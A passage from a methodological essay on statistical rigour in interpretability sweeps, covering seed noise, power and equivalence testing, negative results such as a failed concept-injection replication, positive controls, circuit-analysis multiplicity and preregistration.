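Two dictionaries can also contain the same direction but use it on different tokens. A TopK autoencoder selects the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero, so a small difference in scores can turn off a feature near the cutoff. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied graphs that predict how features at one layer affect features at the next. Much of a graph was lost when it was transferred to a dictionary trained with another seed and each dictionary kept only the features it had selected. The lost part involved features just below the cutoff. Comparing only the selected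 features therefore makes two dictionaries look more different than they are.

### Fine-tuning effects and run-to-run noise

Some differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version would change if the fine-tuning were rerun with another seed, but researchers often compare the base model with only one fine-tuned version and attribute all the differences to fine-tuning. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much the differences change between seeds.

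They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on examples of software function calls, using four new seeds in addition to an earlier run. They represented each model as a network of the 10,000 strongest links between features at layer 14 and features at layer 22. A link is strong if its two features tend to be active on the same prompts. All models shared the same pair of dictionaries, trained on the base model, so dictionary seeds didn't affect the comparison. They measured the distance between two models as one minus the overlap of their links.

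Models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the base model was 0.057 to 0.061 from the fine-tuned ones. This means fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links, and two fine-tuned models differed in about 180.

The distance between two runs includes the noise of both, so it overstates the noise in either one. In a simple model where each run combines a shared change with an independent one, the independent change accounts for roughly 90 of the 300 links, so about 70% of the change is reproducible. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, where the fine-tuned models were 0.022 to 0.026 from each other and 0.044 to 0.045 from the base model.

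Even so, with four runs the p-value for this comparison can't be below 1/5, the same limit as with four random steering directions. This is because, under the null hypothesis that fine-tuning changes the model no more than a rerun does, the base model is just like a fifth run. The six pairwise distances between the runs don't lower the limit, because they come from the same four models.

Comparing two training methods makes better use of the runs. Chen and colleagues also trained four models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After 29 steps, all four models from ordinary fine-tuning were further from the base than all four DPO models. If the methods had equivalent effects, a complete separation in either direction would have a probability of at most

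$$\frac{2 \times 4! \times 4!}{8!} = \frac{1}{35} \approx 0.029.$$

The DPO models were about as far from the base as they were from each other. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect an effect, not as evidence that there is none. Their criterion may be rather strict, since all the runs start from the base model, so it isn't really comparable to another run. If DPO added only independent noise, we would expect the base to be closer to each run than the runs are to each other. The base was farther away than that, which may reflect a change that the DPO models share.

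Hardware added another source of variation. Chen and colleagues withdrew a claim that an effect of DPO grew with training after they redid the analysis using one type of GPU throughout. In the earlier analysis, they had built the base model's network on a different type of GPU from most of the other networks. They counted the models that were further from the base than any two runs were from each other. At 12, 29 and 60 training steps, the counts were 0, 2 and 4 in the earlier analysis, and 3, 1 and 3 with one type of GPU.

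### When only one copy exists

Most large models are trained only once, and nobody will spend millions of dollars retraining one to check a steering result, so the researcher can limit the claim to the existing weights. Everyone who downloads Llama-3.1-8B gets the same weights, so others can test such a claim on new prompts. With the claim limited this way, the between-model term drops out of the standard error, which is 0.005 for 10,000 prompts and a per-prompt standard deviation of 0.5. A monitor that only has to work on one deployed model doesn't need to work on a retrained version, but it needs testing again after an update or further fine-tuning, because the weights have changed.

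The wording of a claim has to match the evidence. "Steering at layer 14 changes this behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B" needs evidence from only one model, but "language models represent this behaviour in their middle layers" needs evidence from many. A single model can still disprove a claim that something holds in every model, or show that something is possible.

To support a claim about retrained models, a researcher can repeat the experiment on small models with public seeds and use the spread across seeds as a rough value for $\sigma_M$. If $\sigma_M$ is 0.04, an effect of 0.06 in one large model is only 1.5 standard errors from zero for that claim, however many prompts the researcher used. The spread may be wider in large models, since Bali and colleagues found more variation between runs in deeper models, and only the largest Pythia size had outliers.

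Armstrong and colleagues tested 11 models from different families, which vary in design and training data as well as seed. A result that holds in all of them supports a broader claim than one that holds across seeds of a single design. But if the results differ, the researcher can't tell whether the seed, the data or the design caused the difference.

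## What a negative result from a sweep shows

When no cell in a sweep passes the test, the effect may be absent or too small to matter. The test may also have too few examples to detect it, or the experiment may contain a mistake, such as a patch that never reached the right activation. A p-value above 0.05 is compatible with all three explanations.

### Power and the smallest detectable effect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a normally distributed estimate with standard error $\mathrm{SE}$, a two-sided test at level $\alpha$ has 80% power when the true effect is

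$$(z_{1-\alpha/2} + 0.84)\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the number of standard errors that an estimate must reach to be significant. The extra 0.84 puts the true effect far enough above this threshold for 80% of estimates to pass it. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the two numbers add up to 2.8. In the running example, where the standard error is 0.05, steering has to raise the rate by 0.14 for the researcher to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

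A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold and therefore the smallest detectable effect.

| Cells tested | Standard errors needed for significance | Effect detected with 80% power, 100 prompts per cell | Prompts per cell to detect an effect of 0.10 | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 200 | 200 |
| 32 | 3.16 | 0.20 | 400 | 13,000 |
| 110 | 3.51 | 0.22 | 470 | 52,000 |
| 800 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 590 | 470,000 |

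A wide sweep can therefore miss an effect that a narrow test would find. If steering raises the rate by 0.14 in exactly one cell, a researcher who planned to test only that cell has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with about 11% in the corrected sweep over 800 cells. The sweep is more likely to detect the effect if neighbouring cells have it too.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect (MDE) before running an experiment, and not running it if no feasible sample could detect the effect. It also recommends reporting the MDE with any negative result, because without it readers can't tell how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

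### Equivalence tests

Before concluding that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to choose a smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would change a conclusion or a decision. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set this threshold at 5 percentage points for differences within a group of eight models, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points.

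An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects as large as $\delta$, the smallest effect of interest. The usual version uses two one-sided tests. One has the null hypothesis that the true effect is $\delta$ or more, and the other that it is $-\delta$ or less. If the researcher can reject both at 0.05, the effect is probably between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The procedure is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside $\pm\delta$.

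Suppose steering in one cell gives a rate of 0.52 instead of 0.50, and the smallest effect of interest is 0.05. With 100 prompts, the 90% interval for the gain runs from −0.06 to 0.10, so the researcher has neither found an effect nor ruled out one that matters. With 2,500 prompts, the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.036, so the gain is statistically significant but too small to be of interest.

Showing that a sweep has no effect anywhere takes far more data, because every cell has to pass the equivalence test. With 800 independent cells, no real effects and a margin of 0.05, a researcher would need about 2,800 prompts per cell, or over two million responses, for an 80% chance that every cell passes.

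Whether two conditions count as equivalent also depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route each token to specialised subnetworks. With a margin of 0.02 in the training objective, five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the results can therefore choose the conclusion. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, adopted a margin of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion, after obtaining its main results. All five of its comparisons passed, but the paper discloses the timing and treats the result as exploratory.

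Carmichael compared linear probes with small neural networks and set the margin at 0.03, twice the spread among a model's three best layers, so the margin did not depend on the difference being tested. The test used one average difference for each of ten models, which made the model the unit of replication.

The margin for calling a result null shouldn't grow just because there is less data. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tested whether position affects results on a sycophancy benchmark. It used a margin of 4.5 points for one test with 196 items and 15.2 points for another with fewer items. It sensibly calls the first result a confirmed null and the second unresolved, because a 15-point shift would matter regardless of the number of items.

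When nobody has agreed on a margin, a researcher can report the tightest one that the data support, which is

$$|\text{estimate}| + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because it has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. For one effect, estimated at −0.088 standard deviations, its data exclude effects of 0.174 or more in either direction. In another test the bound was 0.427, so wide that the paper does not count the result as a null.

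### Concept injection in Llama 3.1 405B

The LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to reproduce Lindsey's concept-injection result in a large open model. Lindsey reported a success rate of about 20% in Claude Opus 4.1.

The author injected vectors for two concepts, love and all capitals, at layer 84 of 126, with strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. There were two versions of the prompt and 20 trials for each combination, for a total of 400 trials, plus 80 without an injection. Another language model judged the answers. A success had to meet the same four criteria as in Lindsey's study, which include naming the right concept and staying coherent.

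None of the 400 trials met all four criteria, and there were no false positives. A finer search over strengths and a further sweep at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing. At low strengths the text was coherent but the concept didn't appear in it. At high strengths the model named the concept but wrote nonsense, such as long runs of the word "caps". For the "all capitals" concept, the shift from coherent text to nonsense came at a strength of about 11.

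The number of trials was enough to rule out a high success rate in the tested cells. If the true rate in one cell were 20%, the chance of no successes in 20 trials would be about 1%. A 5% rate would be much easier to miss, with a 36% chance of no successes.

The sample of concepts is far smaller, at only two. A 20% success rate could mean that each concept works in 20% of trials, or that 20% of concepts work in every trial and the rest never work. In the second case, there is a 64% chance that two randomly chosen concepts would both fail, however many trials the researcher ran. The author chose concepts that had worked in Claude, but acknowledges that they may be unusually hard for Llama.

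The choice of layers is a bigger problem, because the attempted replication never tested a layer below 70. Lederman and Mahowald ran a similar experiment on the same model with 821 concepts, at layers 20 to 90 in steps of 10. The model claimed to detect an injection in 31.7% of usable answers at layer 30 but only 4.3% at layer 70. It named the right concept in 12.9% at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. At a 0.7% success rate, the replication would have had about three successes in 400 trials, and fewer once incoherent answers counted as failures. Its result of zero successes is therefore close to what one would expect for late layers from these figures.

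The two studies used different criteria. Lederman and Mahowald excluded most incoherent answers from their rates and used a lenient judge, so some of their successes would fail the stricter test. They also argue that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate processes. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at later layers. A model could therefore detect an injection and still fail a test that requires it to name the concept.

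The replication concludes that introspection by Lindsey's standard isn't a general property of large models with post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It also offers the "weakly held conclusion" that this introspection comes from Anthropic's own post-training in very large models, but doesn't claim that the negative result proves this. Other possible explanations it lists include different injection code and weights compressed to 8 bits.

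One model without the ability would disprove the general claim, but this negative result doesn't show that Llama lacks it, because the sweep left out the most promising layers. The explanation based on Anthropic's training has even less support, since the experiment didn't vary the training. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reports that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B named the injected concept in 20% of trials under Lindsey's procedure.

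A commenter on the post pointed to *Introspection or entropy?*, which repeated concept injection on 14 open models and traced the shifts towards "yes" to how confident each model was in its answer before the injection. The researcher who ran the replication found this explanation plausible but replied that the paper couldn't settle the question about Anthropic's training without a Claude model in the sample.

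### A patching sweep that found no site

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, added a right or wrong answer to each of 300 questions and compared the resulting activations. For example, a prompt about which number to dial for an ambulance in the US ended in either "911" or "999". In LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, applying the output layer to intermediate activations from the wrong-answer run gave the wrong answer up to 11.5 times the probability of the right one.

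To find where this preference arises, Marín patched the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time. The score is the share of the right answer's logit that the patch recovers, where 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. In LLaMA-2, average recovery was close to zero at every depth. In Mistral, it was 0.32 on questions that need specialist knowledge, but the effect was inconsistent across layers. Marín reports finding no localised site in either model with single-layer patching.

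Marín also cites the large standard deviation across questions, 0.96, as a reason for not naming a site in Mistral. But this measures how much individual questions differ, not how uncertain their average is. If the average of 0.32 covers all 182 questions of this kind and they are independent, its standard error is 0.07, so the average is well above zero. The inconsistency across layers is the better reason for not naming a site.

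The null result from single-layer patching is compatible with both a process distributed over many layers and a localised one, so it favours neither explanation, as Marín also points out. A localised process could escape single-layer patching if, for instance, two layers must both carry the right information before the answer changes. *ObserverBench* (2026) notes that interactions between components can hide or inflate patching effects. Patching several consecutive layers together, or patching only chosen directions within the stream, could help to distinguish the two explanations.

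A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, gave the opposite result. Patching appeared to recover the right answer at every layer, with average recovery around 1 and as high as 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín traced this to a bug. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name from the other two models, and the code for that name misaligned the saved activations with the layers that received them, so the patch inserted nearly finished activations at every layer. Marín excluded the model until a corrected run. Without the impossible score of 1.38, the error could have been mistaken for evidence that every layer holds the answer.

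The two remaining models need a similar check. The protocol requires single-token answers, so the two runs are identical up to the answer token. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream at that token, everything the model computes afterwards matches the right-answer run, and recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. If the patch covers only earlier tokens, it replaces activations with identical ones and changes nothing. The sweep could not locate the process in either case, and neither case would produce recoveries that average zero but vary widely between questions. The null result may therefore reflect the patching code more than the models.

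The study also contains a false null. All the measurements in Qwen2 1.5B were at chance, and Marín at first took this as evidence of a size threshold at around 1.6 billion parameters. The revised paper attributes the result to Qwen2 splitting some answers into several tokens, which made the code read activations from the wrong position. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B does show the effect.

### Positive controls

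A positive control is a case where the effect is known to exist, usually because the researcher created it. If the experiment can't detect the effect there, its other null results are only weak evidence that the effect is absent. More data wouldn't have helped with StableLM-2 or Qwen2, because the code was faulty and a larger sample would only have made the estimate of its output more precise.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a positive control for an ablation test. The test removes a feature's direction from the activations and checks whether predictions of a related word get worse. The control instead removes the direction along which that word's logit rises fastest, which should worsen those predictions most.

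| Model and layer | Features tested | Control detected | Control had the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 110 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 94 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 102 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 99 | 7% | 93% |

At layer 8 of the smaller model, a null result for a feature is informative because the test detected every control. At layer 8 of the larger model, removing the control direction usually damaged predictions of the word less than it damaged other predictions. The control failed there, so the 7% detection rate doesn't measure the test's sensitivity, and a null result at that layer is uninterpretable. The paper uses the control only in the smaller model. It acknowledges that using the same score to judge both the control's validity and its detection may inflate the smaller model's detection rates.

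A positive control's effect also needs to be about as large as the smallest effect of interest. Detecting a rise of 0.40 in the rate of a behaviour doesn't show that a sweep could detect a rise of 0.10. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* therefore recommends a graded series of controls, from no effect to a strong one. A useful control for the Llama replication would be to run the same code with the same judge at layer 30, using concepts that Lederman and Mahowald found the model could detect. The nonsense about capitals shows that the injections reached the model, but not that the set-up could have registered a success.

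Claims of equivalence need the same protection, because insensitive measurements hide real differences. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a different kind of router, whose loss was 0.033 lower than the best of the designs it found equivalent. The 90% interval for this difference, 0.025 to 0.041, excluded zero, so the measurements could detect a gap about as large as the equivalence margin.

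### 141 hypotheses about biological models

Readers get a distorted picture if researchers publish only positive studies, even when each study is sound. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how large the distortion can be. A language model proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells, and the paper reports every outcome.

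Of the 141 hypotheses, about 70 were clearly negative, 30 were inconclusive, and 40 had results at least in the expected direction. About 27 of those 40 passed their primary control, such as a comparison with shuffled data. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest control, which compared each result with the highest threshold from several kinds of shuffling and matching. If all 141 hypotheses had been false, about seven would have passed a single test with a 5% false-positive rate.

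If only the 40 positives had appeared, readers would have concluded that these networks encode almost any biological structure one looks for. They wouldn't have known that the success rate was 28%, or that it fell to about 10% under the strictest control.

The size of an effect didn't reliably show whether it would survive strict controls. At least 15 hypotheses had large raw effects that vanished under such controls. One raised the AUROC by 0.112 for recognising pairs of genes that regulate each other, but it passed in only one of six combinations of tissue and data split. The most robust finding raised the AUROC by less, 0.094, and passed every test. When Kendiukhov added more biological information to this finding, the improvement grew to as much as 0.134, but the finding no longer passed in any of nine combinations.

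Readers would also have misunderstood some of the positive results. scGPT's arrangement of genes contained more loops than shuffled data in at least 11 of 12 layers in every tissue. When a control rewired the connections between neighbouring genes but kept the number of neighbours, none of 24 tests was significant. Someone who saw only the first result would think the loops were a deep property of the model's geometry, when they depend on which genes are neighbours.

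Selective publication would have been especially misleading about whether individual genes can be matched between the two networks. Kendiukhov tried 19 methods, and only one showed promise, passing its controls in two of three tissues. If he had published only that result, the method would have seemed to work, but it passed only two of nine checks when he repeated it with more seeds. Without a record of the other 18 failures, other researchers would probably have tried many of the same methods.

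Some hypotheses may have failed because the reference databases of gene regulation are incomplete, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Most of the robust results came from immune tissue, where the databases are also more complete. A strict control also has less power, so a hypothesis that passed the primary control and failed the strictest one may still be true. The language model built new hypotheses on earlier successes, so the hypotheses aren't independent, and several of the robust positives may be variations on one finding.

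## How to report the search and its selection choices

The axes of a heat map show layers, token positions and strengths, but not the researcher's other choices. Before patching, the researcher decides how to score the output, what to replace a removed activation with, how to alter the prompt, how large an effect must be to count, how to average over tokens and how to word the prompts. Two scores, three replacements, two ways of averaging and three prompt templates make 36 versions of the same sweep, and a paper usually describes only one of them.

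A correction for 800 cells doesn't account for the other 35 versions if the researcher tried some of them and kept the one that worked. A researcher who runs only one version can introduce the same bias by looking at early results before choosing the score. That choice is a search, even though it leaves no discarded runs, because different data would have led to a different score.

### Choices that change the result

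*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses an imaginary audit of a model that flags heart attacks to show how the choice of score can change the results. The audited study patches components and measures the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that looked important have no effect or the opposite effect. Suppose a patch raises the probability of both labels from 0.30 to 0.40 by making unrelated words less likely. The probability of "urgent" rises by a third, but the logit difference stays at zero.

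The number of tokens patched can matter even more. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether three small models hold information about an object's name after reading a description of the object. It patched activations from the description into a prompt that doesn't describe the object, and compared the effect with patching from descriptions of other objects. Halfway through the network, patching all the description's tokens raised the log-probability of the name by 6.8 to 16.6, while patching only the last token of the prompt raised it by 0.06 to 0.15 for the main set of descriptions. Cárdenas Piepereit acknowledges that patching every token comes close to pasting in the description itself.

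The severity of an intervention is another such choice. Asiaee compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a compressed version of it by swapping internal values between images in both networks and checking whether their answers still matched. The answers matched in 98% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%.

### 18,480 versions of one circuit analysis

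In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how far such choices can change a conclusion. The task for GPT-2 small was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name. Each analysis was a search of the model's connections for a circuit that explains this behaviour.

Mahale took every option from published code. There were seven methods for scoring connections, seven ways to replace the activations outside the circuit, four ways to alter the prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt templates and five seeds. Two of the replacement methods don't use an altered prompt, so the number of versions is

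$$7 \times (5 \times 4 + 2) \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480.$$

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. Each statement gives the layer band where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Only 7,561 versions produced a statement. One scoring method crashed every time, which removed 2,640 versions, and in another 8,279 no circuit met the threshold. Two of the remaining versions, picked at random, gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41% of them, was that the circuit is distributed in the early layers, and the next, given by 28%, was that it is sparse and in the late layers.

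When Mahale compared only versions with the same metric, the rate of disagreement fell from 73% to 59%. Matching any other single choice lowered it by no more than about 3 points. Matching the seed, which selected the prompts, lowered it by only 0.1 points.

Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and the statement includes the size class, so versions that select circuits of very different sizes will usually disagree. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size and repeated each comparison with random circuits of the same sizes.

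| Pairs compared | Part of the statement compared | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Layer band and size class | 73% | 68% |
| Equal size | Layer band and size class | 27% | 42% |
| Equal size | Layer band only | 27% | 38% |

In the first row, the discovered circuits look less consistent than random ones because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 attention heads and MLPs in the model, so it always leads to the same statement. About 45% of the circuits are that large, so nearly half of the random ones agree automatically. Discovered circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections are more concentrated and still led to three different statements. At equal size, the discovered circuits are more consistent overall.

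The equal-size figures also average over circuit sizes with very different results. The full statement differed in 45% of pairs of circuits with 10 connections, but in none of the pairs with 5,000 or 10,000. Pairs of 10-connection circuits account for 87% of the disagreement at equal size because there are so many of them. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones up to 200 connections, but less consistent from 500 to 2,000.

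Accuracy rose with circuit size from 0.51 to 0.95, so the smallest circuits did about as well as guessing between the two names. They probably passed because one of the metrics, comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed, and a circuit can be necessary for the task without being sufficient. Many analysts would reject such a circuit. Each of Mahale's options is defensible on its own, but some combinations may not be.

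Mahale also reports that two circuits typically share only 4% of their connections. Differences in circuit size explain much of this too. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside a circuit of 500, their overlap is 10/500, or 2%. Based on the published counts, 47% of all pairs differ so much in size that their overlap could not exceed 4%.

Among circuits with 100 to 2,000 connections, 43% to 58% of equal-sized pairs also led to different statements, so the disagreement isn't limited to the tiny circuits. The study is therefore good evidence that an unreported choice can change a claim about location, at least for this model and task, but the 73% figure is a poor estimate of how often two careful analysts would disagree.

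### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits with different connections may still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, based on experiments on copying, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to predict D. They took tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

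The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but this may not mean that the model used separate mechanisms. Connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on a single band also returned different circuits that performed the same task.

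As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules and confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components. The same tests detected this difference. For the Pythia models, they estimate that the transfer test had 80% power to detect an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed a smaller specialisation.

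This defence works for claims about function. A researcher can say that a model copies rare and common tokens in much the same way, whichever circuit the search returned. It doesn't work for claims that the copying happens in a particular connection or layer, because an equally good circuit may leave that part out. By the same reasoning, finding two different circuits isn't enough to infer two mechanisms.

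Mahale answers that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable even in function. Whether one circuit got an example right barely predicted whether another did (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). This is weak evidence for the smallest circuits, because circuits that guess will succeed on unrelated examples. It is better evidence for the large, accurate circuits, where kappa was still below 0.05. Yet the largest circuits all led to the same statement, so they differed in function without disagreeing about location.

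A report should also state how the circuit was scored. Some evaluations keep only the connections that the search selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second method can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### What a report should contain

The table lists what readers need in order to judge a sweep.

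| What to report | Error that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every setting tried, including abandoned ones, and the number of cells | Correcting for 800 tests after making 2,000 |
| The selection rule and the data it used | Presenting a cell chosen by its test score as if it had been chosen beforehand |
| The result of every cell | Mistaking one point on a broad plateau for a special layer |
| The selected cell's score on selection data and on held-out data, side by side | Reporting luck as part of the effect |
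| Raw and corrected p-values, with the method and the number of tests | Taking the best of 800 p-values at face value |
| What each seed changed | Counting five runs on the same prompts as five replications |
| The controls and the search they went through | Beating a control that had one try against 800 |
| Crashed, excluded and unusable runs, for each setting | Generalising from the settings that happened to survive |

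Abandoned settings are the hardest to report because exploration usually starts before anyone keeps records. Automatically logging each run's settings and date solves most of this problem. For runs made before logging began, a rough count such as "about 50 cells on a smaller model" is much more useful than no count.

The selection rule, including any limit on incoherent text and how ties are broken, has to be exact enough for someone else to apply it to the same results and pick the same cell. An exact rule can still be misleading. Cárdenas Piepereit reports the first layer at which patching had a significant effect, and in one case this was layer 1 of 24, where the gain was at most 0.016 in log-probability. Requiring a gain of at least 0.5 moved the first layer to 10. That result partly reflects the design, because the main analysis switched from patching one token to patching many at 40%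 of the network's depth, which is layer 10.

Reporting the result for every prompt in every cell is more useful than reporting only averages. Readers can apply a Bonferroni or Holm correction with just averages and sample sizes, but they need the individual results to run a max-statistic permutation test. File size is rarely an obstacle. The 80,000 yes-or-no outcomes in the running example fit into 10 kilobytes.

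Failed runs matter most when some settings fail more often than others. In Mahale's study, each of the four metrics was meant to supply a quarter of the results. The threshold rule discarded 0.3% of versions under comprehensiveness but 78% under sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the final results. A reader who didn't know the discard rates would assume the overall figures weight the four metrics equally.

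### Preregistering a sweep

Preregistration means writing down the analysis before seeing the results, in a form that others can check later. The plan for a sweep needs to specify the grid, the metric, the selection rule, the test, the held-out data and the outcomes that would count against the hypothesis. It doesn't have to predict the winning layer.

Mahale saved the plan as a tagged version in a code repository before the main sweep, along with two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Later changes went into an append-only file. Each entry records the date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result.

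A small trial before the plan was final showed that the threshold rule would discard far more versions under some metrics than others. Mahale disclosed this and kept the rule. When one scoring method crashed in the main sweep, Mahale reported the loss and left the bug in place because the sweep was testing the published library.

The plan specified a poor analysis. It pooled circuits of all sizes when comparing the discovered circuits with random ones, which makes the discovered circuits look less consistent. Mahale reported that result as planned and added an equal-size comparison that reverses it, so readers can see which analysis came first and why the second is better.

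Cárdenas Piepereit made a larger change to the plan. It originally compared two groups of objects that a model couldn't name. In one group, the model could still pick out the right description, and in the other it couldn't. The second group contained only 27, 5 and 6 objects in the three models, so Cárdenas Piepereit instead compared the first group with objects that the model named correctly. Cárdenas Piepereit made this change after counting the groups but before measuring any activations for the main analysis.

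After a trial on six objects, Cárdenas Piepereit also removed one control from the criterion for success. The paper gives the results under both versions, and all nine verdicts are the same. The first draft left out a check that the plan required, and an internal review led Cárdenas Piepereit to restore it. Without a written plan, probably nobody would have noticed the omission.

Plans should also include a category for inconclusive results, which Angdembay's rule for retrained detectors lacked.

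According to the abstract, no outside registry holds Cárdenas Piepereit's plan. The plan is protected by a SHA-256 hash, which is a short code computed from a file, and editing the file changes the code. A reader who has the plan and the hash can confirm that they match, but the hash doesn't prove when the plan was written. Someone could write and hash a plan after seeing the results, or hash several plans and publish only the one that fits the results.

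Posting the plan's hash to an independent site with a reliable date would show that the plan wasn't written later. Dates in a code repository need similar outside confirmation, because the person who saves a version can set its date. A public registry that lists all of a researcher's plans also makes it harder to hide the ones that failed, but no registry can prove that the researcher hadn't already looked at the data. An internal plan is still useful to a reader who trusts the researcher's dates, because it separates planned analyses from later ones.

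### Existing guidance

In a four-item checklist for experiments that intervene on a model, Asiaee asks researchers to state which prompts and interventions the score averages over, report a confidence sequence as well as the estimate, and disclose any sampling that adapted to earlier results. Researchers who scan many components must also either correct for the search or state that their intervals are optimistic because they were computed after selection. Of the three sets of guidance compared here, this one addresses selection most directly, but Asiaee doesn't ask researchers to report the settings they abandoned.

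Lan and colleagues want the field to develop common auditing standards. They cite two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn a mathematical operation. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Their ten steps for auditing a patching study include collecting the code and seeds, reproducing some of the results, and repeating the analysis with other metrics, altered prompts and seeds. None of the steps involves checking how many layers or components the researcher tried, so an auditor could complete all ten and still accept the best of 800 cells without accounting for how it was selected. Elsewhere, Lan and colleagues do recommend reporting negative cases.

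They also propose an online platform where researchers can post failed replications and partial results that wouldn't be enough for a paper. This could help with abandoned sweeps if people use it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, propose numerical measures of stability. One is the average similarity between the features or circuits found with different seeds. Another measures how much an intervention's effect varies between paraphrases of the same prompt. It is one minus the variance of the effect divided by its mean square, so effects of 0.1 and 0.3 on two paraphrases score 0.8, and identical effects score 1. For sensitivity to settings, they use

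$$\frac{\text{highest result} - \text{lowest result}}{\text{average result}},$$

taken over all the settings tested.

Like the best score in a sweep, this last measure grows with the number of settings even if the settings don't really differ. In the running example, with independent errors and a true rate of 0.50 everywhere, it would average about 0.21 for 4 settings, 0.41 for 32 and 0.64 for 800. Testing more settings will therefore make a team's results look less stable. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the average is close to zero, as it often is in patching. The standard deviation between settings, after subtracting the part due to sampling error, avoids both problems.

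Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting fragile findings alongside robust ones, and reporting results on all five of their evaluation dimensions instead of only the favourable ones. Following this advice would prevent more errors than reporting any single stability score.

### Cost and exploration

Most items in the table above only require the researcher to publish what already exists, but the rest require extra experiments. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full evaluation may be too resource-intensive for large studies, and putting many control directions through a full search can take far more compute than the original sweep. Measuring the selected cell on held-out prompts usually takes the least compute of the extra experiments and should come first. A researcher who lacks the compute for a control can say so and make a weaker claim.

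Some also worry that standards will discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that the community should drop any rule nobody can justify. Others think it is too early for standards. Lan and colleagues answer that first drafts would at least show where researchers disagree, and that general methods such as patching and steering are likely to last.

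This is convincing for disclosure, which doesn't forbid any experiment, but less so for preregistering early exploration, where each result suggests the next test and a plan could be out of date within hours. A researcher can explore freely, then preregister only the confirmatory run. This needn't take long. Mahale fixed the decision thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the paper 12 August, while Cárdenas Piepereit froze the plan five days before the date on the paper.

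A more serious risk, which Lan and colleagues also warn about, is that a complete checklist makes a weak study look rigorous. Researchers can disclose everything and still use a metric that misses the mechanism. Asiaee makes the same point about confidence intervals, which show how precisely a researcher measured a score but not whether it was the right score to measure.

### A misleading report and a better one

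The two reports below describe the 800-cell steering example. All the numbers in them are invented. The first is short and leaves out the search:

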